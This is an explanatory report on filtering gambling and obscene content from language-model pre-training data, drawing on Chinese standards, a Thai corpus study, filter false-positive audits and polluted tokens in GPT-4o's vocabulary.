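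Developers could pass the automated check without learning anything, even though it looks stricter. According to TC260-003, classifiers are generally used both to filter the data and to assess it. If a developer uses the same classifier and threshold for both, every remaining page will pass, because the filter kept only pages that scored below the threshold. In the earlier example, the pass rate would be 100% with 3,600 explicit pages still in the corpus. Using a different tool for the assessment would provide new information, but a tool that finds only half of the bad pages and raises no false alarms would still pass a corpus that is 4% bad.

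The check of 1,000 filtered items could be the most demanding of the four. If the sample contains no bad items, then no more than 0.3% of the data is bad, at 95% confidence. But the State Administration for Market Regulation's rule, read literally, also lets a developer pass by recording the bad items in the sample and leaving them out of training. A developer who finds 20 bad pages in the sample could delete only those, and about 2% of the remaining data would still be bad.

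It is also unclear how firmly the authorities apply these rules. When Georgetown's translators published the companion standard in English in May 2026, they wrote that its stricter measures might be hard to enforce because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce.

Both TC260-003 and the companion standard list obscenity as a risk, under the promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography. The word "promotion" presumably leaves room for sex education. Neither list mentions gambling. It could fall under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", since most gambling is illegal in mainland China, but each developer has to make that connection. TC260-003 recommends at least 200 keywords for each risk in this group, and a developer could reach that number for "other content" without including any casino terms.

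## What happened when a Thai corpus was filtered for gambling and obscenity?

The fullest published account of filtering gambling text from a pre-training corpus describes Mangosteen, a Thai corpus of 47.4 billion tokens that Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues released in July 2025. They trained one classifier for gambling pages and another for obscene ones, ran both over Thai web text, and trained language models on the results.

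The team began by complaining that FineWeb2's makers had cleaned more than 1,000 languages with largely the same rules and left pages from gambling websites in the Thai part. They didn't estimate how many, but official figures suggest that Thailand has a lot of gambling websites. Thailand's Public Relations Department (2026), in *Thai Government Blocks Over 437,000 Illegal Websites in Crackdown*, reported that the authorities blocked 437,473 web addresses between October 2025 and February 2026, 362,482 of them (83%) for online gambling. That share may be high because officials looked hardest for gambling, but a Thai corpus builder who relied on UT1, the French blocklist with about 820 adult sites for every gambling site, would surely miss most gambling pages.

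There had been at least one earlier attempt, the *Thai CulturaX Clean dataset*. It is the Thai text from CulturaX, an older multilingual web corpus, without content that promotes gambling, pornography or narcotics. It has 16,768,585 lines and about 8.7 billion words. The cleaning code is in a GitHub account called "wannaphong", which is presumably Wannaphong Phatthiyaphaibun's own. The dataset's description doesn't include the number of lines removed or any error rates, so it is hard to learn much from it.

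### Adapting an English pipeline

The Mangosteen team adapted the code behind Dolma, the English corpus. *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* (2026), published by Ai2, the American research institute that made Dolma, quotes Phatthiyaphaibun as saying that they had too few developers to build a pipeline from scratch. Some of Dolma's steps failed badly on Thai. Deleting repeated sentences and paragraphs removed almost all of the text, because Thai doesn't mark the ends of sentences as English does. The team therefore removed duplicates only by web address and by whole document. The same difficulty may explain why Mangosteen's content classifiers classify whole pages, while Dolma's classify single sentences.

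The team labelled a training page as gambling or obscene if it contained at least three different words from that category's word list. They expanded the gambling examples with pages that a language model had identified as promoting gambling, and people checked a random sample of the data. Both classifiers use fastText and start from word vectors that other researchers had trained on general text.

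The ready-made vectors and the language model should help the gambling classifier find pages that the word list misses. A new slang term for betting may already have a vector close to those of the listed words, and a language model can recognise a promotion that contains only one or two listed words. One of the team's examples of short, poor-quality text is a 24-word passage from a site called UFAPOWERBET. The passage describes the site as Thailand's best sports news website, and only the name relates to gambling.

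However, the language model only added gambling examples. The team's description doesn't suggest that it also removed news reports or helpline pages that the word list had wrongly labelled as gambling. The people who checked the sample may have caught some of these errors, but the paper doesn't give its size or how often they disagreed with the labels. The word list was the only source of labels for obscene pages, so medical and sex-education pages were at particular risk of being mislabelled.

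The paper also omits the number of training pages, the name of the language model, the thresholds, and the precision and recall of both classifiers. The model card for the team's finished language model, AI Singapore and VISTEC's *WangchanLION-v3* (2025), links to the corpus, the models and the code but has no accuracy figures for the filters either. The missing accuracy figures are the study's most serious gap, but outsiders can estimate the accuracy themselves by running the released pipeline up to the last step and reading samples of what the classifiers remove and keep.

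Other Thai developers have published scores for related classifiers. SCB 10X's *Typhoon Safety Model* detects harmful text in Thai and English, and its sensitive Thai topics include gambling. It scored 88.5 on those topics in Thai, compared with 50.9 for random guessing, but SCB 10X did not publish a separate score for gambling. One of the model's sample inputs is a user asking how to win at gambling, which is quite different from a casino's web page.

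*An Ensemble Model of Dual Learning for Gambling and Pornographic Websites Classification* is closer to what a corpus builder needs. It describes a collection of 3,000 websites chosen for Thai users, split equally among pornographic, gambling and harmless sites. The Mangosteen team could have used a collection like this to roughly estimate recall, but any estimate of precision would have been unreliable because two-thirds of the websites belong to the target categories.

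### How many pages the filters removed

The team published the size of the corpus after each step, both for raw Common Crawl text and for the Thai part of FineWeb2:

| Stage | Common Crawl: documents | Common Crawl: tokens | FineWeb2: documents | FineWeb2: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 202 million | 231 billion | 35.9 million | 51.4 billion |
| After language identification | 175 million | 206 billion | 35.9 million | 51.3 billion |
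| After quality rules | 35.6 million | 54.6 billion | 19.1 million | 30.4 billion |
| After deduplication | 26.0 million | 40.7 billion | 17.9 million | 27.8 billion |
| After content filters | 25.1 million | 38.6 billion | 17.1 million | 26.0 billion |

The content filters removed about 0.9 million of the Common Crawl documents that had reached this step (3.5%) and about 0.8 million of those from FineWeb2 (4.5%). FineWeb2 lost the larger share even though its makers had already cleaned it, which fits the team's complaint.

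These figures for the content step combine removals by three filters, which target gambling, obscenity and personal data such as Thai phone numbers. The team didn't publish separate counts for each filter. They wrote that the gambling filter was among the filters that removed most of the text, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures, because the whole content step removed less than 1% as many Common Crawl documents as the quality rules did. Perhaps they meant that the gambling filter removed more than the other two content filters.

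Earlier steps had already removed a great deal of gambling and pornography, so a total of 0.9 million does not mean that the Thai web has little of either. The quality rules included a list of offensive Thai and English words and a minimum page length. The team raised that minimum from Dolma's 50 words to 200 after finding that shorter Thai pages were mostly low-quality or from pornography and gambling sites. In their sample of 200,000 raw pages, roughly 41% had fewer than 200 words, compared with about 9% under 50.

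The short pages printed as examples show why the length rule works as a crude gambling filter. One has 81 words and repeats an offer of free credit among the names of slot games and casino sites. Another has 78 words and promotes baccarat, writing the Thai word for it with spaces, as บา คา ร่า instead of บาคาร่า. The length rule doesn't depend on spelling, so it can catch that page even if a word list with only the normal spelling misses it.

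The same examples include an advertisement for a used Toyota, a notice about library software, a film synopsis and the broadcast times of a television programme on energy policy. The rule removes these too, along with any short helpline page. To test whether short pages were worse, the team measured how well a Thai language model predicted them. Median perplexity, for which lower is better, was 707 with a 50-word minimum and 693 with a 171-word minimum. The difference is only about 2%, though it is statistically significant because the sample is so large. The team acknowledged that training models with different minimums would have been a better test, but they lacked the resources to do it.

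The classifiers therefore processed only longer pages. The table's figures imply that the documents they removed averaged about 2,300 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for all documents at that stage, though some of the lost tokens may be personal data cut from pages that stayed. Because the simpler rules ran first, the classifiers' removals don't show how common gambling is in the raw crawl. Measuring that would require running the gambling classifier on a sample of it and having people check the results.

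### Did the filtered text train better models?

The team trained a small language model on 10 billion tokens of text from each stage, using GPT-2's design with 124 million parameters. They tested the models on Thai tasks from two benchmarks. The first was *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Its language-generation score combines translation and summarisation, and its instruction-following score measures whether a model's answers have the requested format. The second was the Thai LLM Benchmark, from which the team used the translation, summarisation and question-answering tasks.

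| Common Crawl text used for training | SEA-HELM: generation | SEA-HELM: instructions | Thai LLM Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 3.09 | 11.00 | 2.08 |
| After language identification | 4.43 | 14.00 | 2.07 |
| After quality rules | 12.29 | 23.00 | 2.50 |
| After deduplication | 6.59 | 18.00 | 2.52 |
| After content filters | 10.60 | 25.00 | 2.53 |

The generation score rose from 6.59 to 10.60 with the content filters, but remained below its level of 12.29 before deduplication, when the text still contained duplicates, gambling and pornography. The team based its case for the full pipeline on the average of the two SEA-HELM scores, which was only 0.16 higher at the end (17.80) than after the quality rules (17.64).

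It seems more likely that these scores can move by several points by chance than that deduplication really halved the model's score. The team reported one model for each setting, and another model trained on the same text with a different random start might have scored quite differently. The samples of text may also have differed a lot. If the team drew each 10 billion tokens at random, the models trained on text from before and after the content filters shared only about a quarter of their training text, even though the filters removed only about 5% of the tokens.

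The model's score on the Thai LLM Benchmark rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. The model is so small that it can hardly do the tasks, and its scores are close to zero throughout, so this result isn't evidence that the filters do nothing.

Even if the improvement were reliable, it would be unclear which filter caused it, because the team added the adult, gambling and personal-data filters together. They could have trained three more models, each without one filter, and repeated the training several times for every configuration. A model of this size takes about half a day to train on one modern GPU, by a rough estimate, so the extra runs would have been affordable.

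When the team ran their whole pipeline on FineWeb2, the average SEA-HELM score rose from 11.34 to 15.68, but the Thai LLM Benchmark score fell from 2.55 to 2.49. Ai2 wrote that the pipeline could remove more than 80% of Common Crawl and nearly half of FineWeb2 while maintaining or improving performance, though the published counts put the FineWeb2 figure slightly over half. That summary is fair for the pipeline as a whole, but nearly all of the reduction came from the steps before the content filters.

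The team did not test any of these small models for safety because GPT-2's results were so far below the baseline that they would all have counted as zero.

### A safety score of 6.62

The team did test the safety of a larger model, WangchanLION-v3. They started from an instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v3, a model for Southeast Asian languages, and continued its pre-training on all of Mangosteen. They then tuned it on Thai instructions and gave three other models the same tuning for comparison.

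| Model | SEA-HELM safety score | Approximate accuracy | Average SEA-HELM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.47 | 51% | 31.54 |
| WangchanLION-v3 | 6.62 | 53% | 43.42 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 17.21 | 59% | 39.31 |
| Typhoon 2 | 23.74 | 62% | 41.46 |

WangchanLION-v3 had the highest average score of the four models but a much lower safety score than SEA-LION v3 or Typhoon 2. The safety test measures whether a model can recognise toxic tweets, not how safely it behaves, so the low score doesn't show that filtering made the model less safe.

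AI Singapore's *SEA Toxicity Detection*, the dataset behind the score, has 1,000 Thai examples. They come from a collection of 3,300 tweets that three annotators labelled as toxic or not, using guidelines with a 44-word dictionary. According to SEACrowd's catalogue entry for the collection, *thai toxicity tweet*, a tweet was toxic if it conveyed harmful, damaging or negative intent. The test therefore covers abuse far more than pornography, and does not specifically cover gambling. Models only have to classify the tweets, not refuse requests or write anything else.

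Susanto and colleagues rescale the results so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so

score = 100 × (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

This is where the approximate accuracies in the table come from. All four models performed fairly close to random guessing. With 1,000 tweets, chance could move each score up or down by about six points, so WangchanLION-v3 may be hardly better than guessing. The gap of nearly 11 points between it and SEA-LION v3 is probably real, but it amounts to only about 53 tweets.

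A model can also lose points for formatting, because the prompt requires a particular Thai word before the answer, and Susanto and colleagues treat an answer without it as blank. WangchanLION-v3 had the highest instruction-following score of the four, so formatting is not an obvious explanation, but the published scores don't rule it out.

Susanto and colleagues described passing their safety tests as necessary but not sufficient for safety. "Necessary" seems too strong for this test, because a model could be poor at labelling rude tweets and still reliably refuse to write pornography or recommend a casino.

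Filtering may have contributed to the low score. A model trained on fewer examples of abusive Thai could well be worse at recognising it, and the offensive-word list among the quality rules seems a likelier cause than the gambling classifier. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The four models were trained on different text, and SEA-LION v3's training data included filtered text from Dolma and FineWeb, so it is not an unfiltered control. The team also compared WangchanLION-v3 with the base version of SEA-LION v3, not with the instruction-following version they had started from. Continued training on so much Thai text may have caused the model to lose some of what that version had learned. The team suspected a similar loss, of world knowledge, when WangchanLION-v3 did worse than other models on some tests of general understanding.

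A proper test would continue pre-training the same model twice, once on the text from just before the content filters and once on the text from just after, and then tune both versions the same way. The team had about 2,000 GPU-hours for the project, which they said was enough for one full trial.

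## Which harmless pages are removed by mistake?

Most harmless pages that content filters remove share vocabulary with pornography or casino promotion. Examples include a leaflet on contraception and a helpline's advice to gamblers. Researchers have found filters wrongly flagging several kinds of text about sex, medicine and law. There is much less direct evidence for gambling, so we have to infer most of the pages at risk from how the classifiers work.

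### Health advice, court cases and gay films

Web filters were blocking sexual health pages by mistake before language models existed. In 2000 the US Congress required schools and libraries that accept federal funding to block online pornography, and the health research organisation KFF then tested the filtering software they used most. Government Technology reported that at the strictest settings, which also covered subjects such as hate speech and gambling, the software blocked 24% of health sites and 50% of sexual health sites. The Advocate (2002) listed a Centers for Disease Control site on sexually transmitted diseases among those blocked. According to KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), stricter settings blocked much more health information but very little extra pornography. The software is now out of date, but anyone who sets a classifier's threshold today faces the same trade-off.

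Newer filters still wrongly flag some medical text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pre-training filters over sentences from Common Crawl. Only the fastText classifier from Dolma flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to look for tiny blood clots. That classifier was trained on Wikipedia editors' comments, which probably mention skin and warts more often in insults than in medical advice.

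Court judgments are at risk because judges quote the words they are ruling on. *Pile of Law* (2022), which introduced a large collection of legal text, tested four toxicity detectors on quotations from three US Supreme Court cases. *Loving* (1967) quoted and struck down a law against interracial marriage, *Hunter* (1969) was another civil rights case, and *Dred Scott* (1857) held that the descendants of slaves could not be citizens. At a threshold of 0.55, two of the four detectors would remove the quotation from *Loving*, one would remove the one from *Hunter*, and none would remove the one from *Dred Scott*, perhaps because its racism is expressed in old-fashioned language.

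These detectors looked for toxicity, but an obscenity filter could easily make the same mistake with a sexual harassment judgment, since judges commonly quote explicit words from the evidence. Scoring longer passages helps, but it can also hide real toxicity. When *Pile of Law* added two sentences before and after each of the 5,000 sentences that one detector had rated most toxic, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Sometimes the context showed that the words were quoted, but scores also fell for passages that were plainly toxic.

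Classifiers give high scores to writing about LGBTQ people because words such as "lesbian" and "gay" are common in both pornography and abusive language. Documented cases include the gay magazine on the UT1 blocklist and a film review that Stranisci and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Automated systems flagged a sentence in the review that praised two characters, a "baby dyke" and a drag queen, but human annotators would have kept it.

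The risk that filters will wrongly remove abuse reporting and fiction is mostly inferred. A survivor's account of rape may name the same acts and body parts as a pornographic story, and a classifier that averages word vectors has little other information to tell them apart. The nearest documented case is HarmFormer, whose false alarms were mostly reports of hateful or violent incidents. A filter that scores a document by its highest-scoring chunk is likely to remove a long novel with one sex scene, though whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted to remove.

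### Gambling pages at risk

The pages in this table are inferred from how classifiers work, and not from an audit of a gambling filter.

| Harmless page | Why it could score high | What could save it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on gambling addiction | It names casinos, bonuses and ways of betting | Words such as "relapse" and "counsellor" |
| A regulator's licensing decision | It lists games, operators and the terms of their offers | Legal phrasing and section numbers |
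| A football report | It may quote odds or carry a bookmaker's advertisement | The account of the match |
| Lottery results | It has little text besides dates, numbers and the name of a game | Almost nothing |
| A probability lesson | It uses dice, cards and roulette wheels | Mathematical vocabulary |

The clues in the last column only help if the classifier was trained on similar pages. Addiction forums may be the hardest case. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* counted a post as a sign of problem gambling if it contained even one statement of a gambling-related cognitive distortion, such as the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. Casino advertising encourages much the same belief, so a gambling filter might give its highest scores to posts by people with the most serious gambling problems.

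*Removing Spam from Web Corpora Through Supervised Learning* (Suchomel, 2020) provides a little evidence on what filtering does to gambling vocabulary in a real corpus. Suchomel trained a fastText classifier on 1,630 hand-labelled pages, 146 of them spam. Most of the spam promoted medicines, financial services, essay-writing services and similar products. He ran the classifier over an English web corpus from 2015, which shrank from 33.1 billion tokens to 18.4 billion, and counted how often certain phrases survived.

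| Phrase | Share of mentions kept |
|---|---|
| "payday loan" | 2.5% |
| "slot machine" | 15.8% |
| "interest rate" | 36.7% |
| "playing cards" | 36.8% |
| "play games" | 53.9% |
| All tokens | 55.4% |

Mentions of "slot machine" were likely to be removed because the phrase is common in casino spam. The loss of "playing cards" is more surprising, since that phrase could just as well come from a page about card tricks or family games. Its mentions fell from roughly 33,500 to 12,300, which is about 6,200 fewer than if it had survived at the same rate as the corpus as a whole.

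Some of the missing mentions were surely on spam pages, but Suchomel did not check how many. He was willing to lose good pages to remove as much spam as possible. The classifier's precision in testing was 71.5%. If that held for the whole corpus, about 5.9 million of the 20.6 million pages it removed were not spam. The counts show that harmless gambling-related vocabulary can disappear along with casino pages, but they don't give an error rate for a gambling filter, because the classifier targeted spam of all kinds.

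Whether a page counts as harmless also depends on what the corpus is for. Suchomel was building a corpus for linguists and counted tables of sports results generated from a database as unwanted text. By that standard, removing a page of lottery numbers is not a mistake, and a language model would probably lose little without such pages either.

### Which people disappear from the text?

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the effects of filters by counting the people mentioned in the text the filters removed. They surveyed 55 technical reports to see which methods developers used, then ran seven filters on five samples from the August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. A program found people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample, which they divided into four groups. The label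 "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText (Dolma) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
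| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The figures are the share of each group's mentions that the filter removed. The word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and fastText removed mentions of women three times as often as mentions of men. For Perspective API, the gap is only about four mentions per sample, which could easily be chance.

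The word list slightly reduced women's share of all mentions, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The stricter quality filter raised women's share to about 24.7%.

Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often, although it was not one of the five most common in the samples. This probably explains part of the gap between women and men. Removing a mention is not necessarily an error, because an obscenity filter should remove a page that advertises a performer's videos, but not her obituary or an interview about working conditions. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted both kinds of page in the same way, so their percentages are not false-positive rates.

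Some of the removals were clearly wrong. The five words from Shutterstock's list that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were selected because they name somebody, so "dick" must often be a man called Dick. The most frequent matches for Hatebase included "married to", which rarely indicates hatred in a biography.

The filters also often flagged different sentences. Profanity Check, another toxicity classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. By the published counts, the two together flagged about 3,900 different sentences, of which roughly 950 were flagged by both. They may detect different things, since the fastText classifier in this test was the one for hate speech, not Dolma's separate classifier for "not safe for work" text. Whether a borderline page is removed depends heavily on which filter the developer chooses.

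The design is also limited to people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it misses pages that name nobody, such as a contraception leaflet. For most of the filters, it counts individual sentences. A filter like C4's, which deletes the whole page for one bad word, would remove many more mentions than this count shows.

### What readers would have kept

In the follow-up by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The filters' usual error rate may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails (the classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs), and such sentences are harder to judge than average.

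The students also weighed the harm of deleting a sentence against the harm of keeping it, which is a different question from whether it is obscene. They favoured keeping 22 sentences for the sake of sex workers' visibility, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad that many corpus builders would want removed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people and filters apply different standards than it is that nearly nine in ten removals are mistakes.

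In the same study, among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Sentences that no filter flagged are not counted, so 76.8% is not the share of all text about transgender people that the list would remove. Dolma's classifier flagged similar shares for the two groups, 20.5% and 23.0%.

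### Do models get worse on the missing subjects?

Two experiments from 2021 are usually cited as evidence that removing toxic text harms models. One of them, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method raised the model's perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned a minority identity. The model also wrote worse continuations of tweets in African American English.

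One of the four methods continues training on non-toxic comments and the other three intervene while the model generates text, so none of them filters a pre-training corpus. Xu and colleagues' explanation may still apply to corpus filters. Annotators who don't know a dialect often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and words that name minorities as toxic.

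In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored pages in the C4 pre-training corpus with Perspective API. They removed pages that scored above a threshold, using three thresholds to make three filtered versions, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Threshold | Pages kept | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
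|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The two milder filters hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. The strictest filter made its predictions worse on both ordinary text and toxic pages. On toxic pages, the model gave the correct next token about two and a half times less probability than before.

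The model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering the data raised loss more on the sentences about female actors. It also raised loss more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. These results are the closest thing to a direct measurement of the harm from wrongful removal. However, the filter targeted rudeness, C4 had already been filtered with Shutterstock's word list, and loss does not measure whether a model answers questions correctly.

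A later study, *Data Caricatures* (2025), tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters for pre-training data and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Such figures are hard to trust, because the study identified the dialect with a classifier trained on tweets, much as Dodge and colleagues had done for C4. When people read C4 pages that this classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, they found features of it in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the study did not train models to test whether the filtering made them worse.

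Removing harmless pages about gambling and sex could make a model less safe. Someone who has lost their savings may ask a chatbot how to block casino websites, or a teenager may ask it about emergency contraception. A model trained on little text about the subject could give wrong advice or fail to recognize that the person needs help. If a filter removes 90% of casino advertisements and 90% of helpline pages, their ratio stays the same, but the model is trained on only a tenth as much of each.

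None of the experiments above tested whether filtering makes models worse at giving advice on gambling or sex. Welbl and colleagues did not ask their models for such advice, and the audits of filters trained no models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It cites an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models worse at most kinds of question answering, though the questions were not specifically about gambling or sex.

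In English, these mistakes may well do little damage. If 0.5% of pages discuss sex harmlessly, as Mendu and colleagues estimated for Common Crawl, the October 2026 crawl has about 10.8 million of them. A filter that wrongly removed half would leave 5.4 million, which is plenty for a model to learn how contraception works. Mistaken removals are more harmful for facts that appear on only a few pages, such as how to join a gambling self-exclusion scheme in a small country, and for languages with little text.

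### How to keep more of them

The most direct remedy is to add more hard negatives, such as helpline pages, to the training data. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, did this for gambling in a commercial chatbot guardrail. For each new category of harm, they have language models write about 2,000 harmful examples and 2,000 harmless ones, in Chinese and English. Every harmless example must be about the same subject as the harmful ones; for gambling, they include advice on avoiding risk and text that discourages betting.

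A second language model then checks the labels, using a written rule to distinguish gambling instructions from academic or anti-gambling discussion. A corpus builder could use the same method but would need whole web pages as examples, because the guardrail's examples are single requests or short exchanges.

Another remedy is to give discussion its own class, as Mendu and colleagues did with "topical" pages. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation tool for chatbots, grades sexual content by severity. Statistics and sex education are in the mildest grade, personal accounts of sexual trauma in the second, sexual fantasies in the third, and detailed hard-core scenes in the most severe. A developer could keep the first two grades and remove the rest, but this would also remove advertisements for condoms, which are fairly harmless but are in the third grade.

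Developers can also exempt trusted sources, such as health services, courts, gambling regulators and addiction charities. This takes little compute and should keep many of the most useful pages. An unconditional exemption would be risky because spammers put casino links on hacked school and government websites, so it is safer to raise the removal threshold for trusted sites, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.95. This still doesn't protect a survivor's blog or a gambler's forum post, because neither would be listed as a trusted source.

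Developers should test each kind of page separately, whichever remedy they choose. Testing a filter on 300 helpline pages is enough to show whether it removes 2% of them or 40%. The overall error rate would not show this difference. If helpline pages are one in 100,000 harmless pages, deleting all of them would raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

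## Which gambling and obscene pages get through?

Gambling and obscene pages have reached the data of at least one large developer, OpenAI. The evidence is in its tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a model reads. Companies that keep their training data secret often publish their tokenizers, and a tokenizer's vocabulary shows which strings were common in the text used to build it.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to get its own token if the tokenizer learns from web text than if it learns from carefully edited text. In the same way, the Chinese slogan 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") could become a token in four merges:

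1. 彩 + 票 gives 彩票 ("lottery ticket").
2. 天 + 天 gives 天天 ("every day").
3. 中 + 彩票 gives 中彩票 ("win the lottery").
4. 天天 + 中彩票 gives the whole slogan.

The first two merges would happen in almost any large Chinese corpus. The last happens only if the slogan is more common than the other pairs that could be added to the vocabulary. English slogans rarely leave this trace, because tokenizers usually split text at spaces first and don't merge across them.

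### Slogans in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept for its later models up to GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. About 1,660 tokens in this vocabulary have three or more Chinese characters. Experts in Chinese linguistics and other fields defined a token as polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless. Twelve people then labelled the tokens, searching Google when unsure. They counted a doubtful token as adult or gambling content if at least three of the top five results were.

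| Category | Example | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | "Win the lottery every day" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | "Green grass", the name of pornographic software | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | "Watch online" | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous | "Leave something for the master" | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | "Legend private server" | 14 | 0.8% |
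| All polluted tokens | | 773 | 46.6% |

Gambling tokens outnumber adult ones by about two to one, so a developer who filtered Chinese text only for pornography would have missed the larger category.

To check other vocabularies, the team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model to classify each token using its top ten Google results. The same group later reported 97% accuracy for this kind of classifier on held-out tokens, in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), but that figure is less impressive because about 77% of the labelled tokens were normal. The classifier found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's, at most 1% of the long Chinese tokens in each.

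Some of those were mistakes. The "adult" tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary include the Chinese for "sex life" and "sexual disease", which any health website might use. Qwen's low count may also be weak evidence about its data, because its developers added common Chinese words to an existing vocabulary instead of relying only on BPE.

Models can mishandle polluted tokens in their vocabularies. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal long tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96.0% of normal tokens and 54.2% of polluted ones, and sometimes produced a different polluted phrase. GPT-4 Turbo has an older vocabulary without these tokens, so it processes the same phrases in smaller pieces. It repeated all of them correctly.

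Users have since seen similar phrases in ordinary use. In January 2026 a forum user reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was writing Chinese gambling phrases into messages and code. Other users reported the same from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same problem in GPT-5.4. The phrases usually appeared where the model should have called a tool, such as a file editor, and the call failed.

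OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could see the characters in one user's log, but did not say what caused them. The user who posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?* could not reproduce the fault after removing two settings from the request, so polluted data may be only part of the explanation. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a reply claims that Google's Gemini and other companies' models have the same problem. These individual complaints don't show how often the problem occurs.

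### What a token can't prove

A gambling slogan that has its own token was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but the model may not have been trained on it, because developers build the tokenizer first and can filter the pre-training corpus afterwards. Zhang, Ren and colleagues acknowledged in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) that the two bodies of text may differ.

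GPT-4o's trouble with polluted tokens could even be a sign that OpenAI's filters worked, because models often mishandle tokens that are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues preferred the explanation that GPT-4o saw these phrases often in pre-training but rarely in post-training. Their tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It analyses the output weights of three open models to see which tokens each model tends to favour together. Qwen2.5-1.5B had groups of words that Miyashita considered too objectionable to print, both before and after post-training. The paper describes no such groups in gpt-oss-120b, although that model's vocabulary has 773 polluted tokens. The unprinted words may be unrelated to sex or gambling, but the vocabulary was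 clearly a poor guide to the test's results.

A token doesn't identify its source either. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) points out that common strings become tokens whether or not a particular dataset was included, so only rare strings are strong evidence of where the text came from.

Estimating how much polluted text a developer used is harder still. BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number usually means a common string. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this relationship on open corpora, fitting a line of the form

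log(frequency) = a + b × log(token number)

where *b* is negative. They applied it to the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the training data. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, which is close.

This shows that 0.5% is possible, but a different mix of pages containing the name equally often could give about the same number. The paper also describes the 0.5% as a share of all the training data in one place and as a share of the Chinese part in another, which would be very different amounts.

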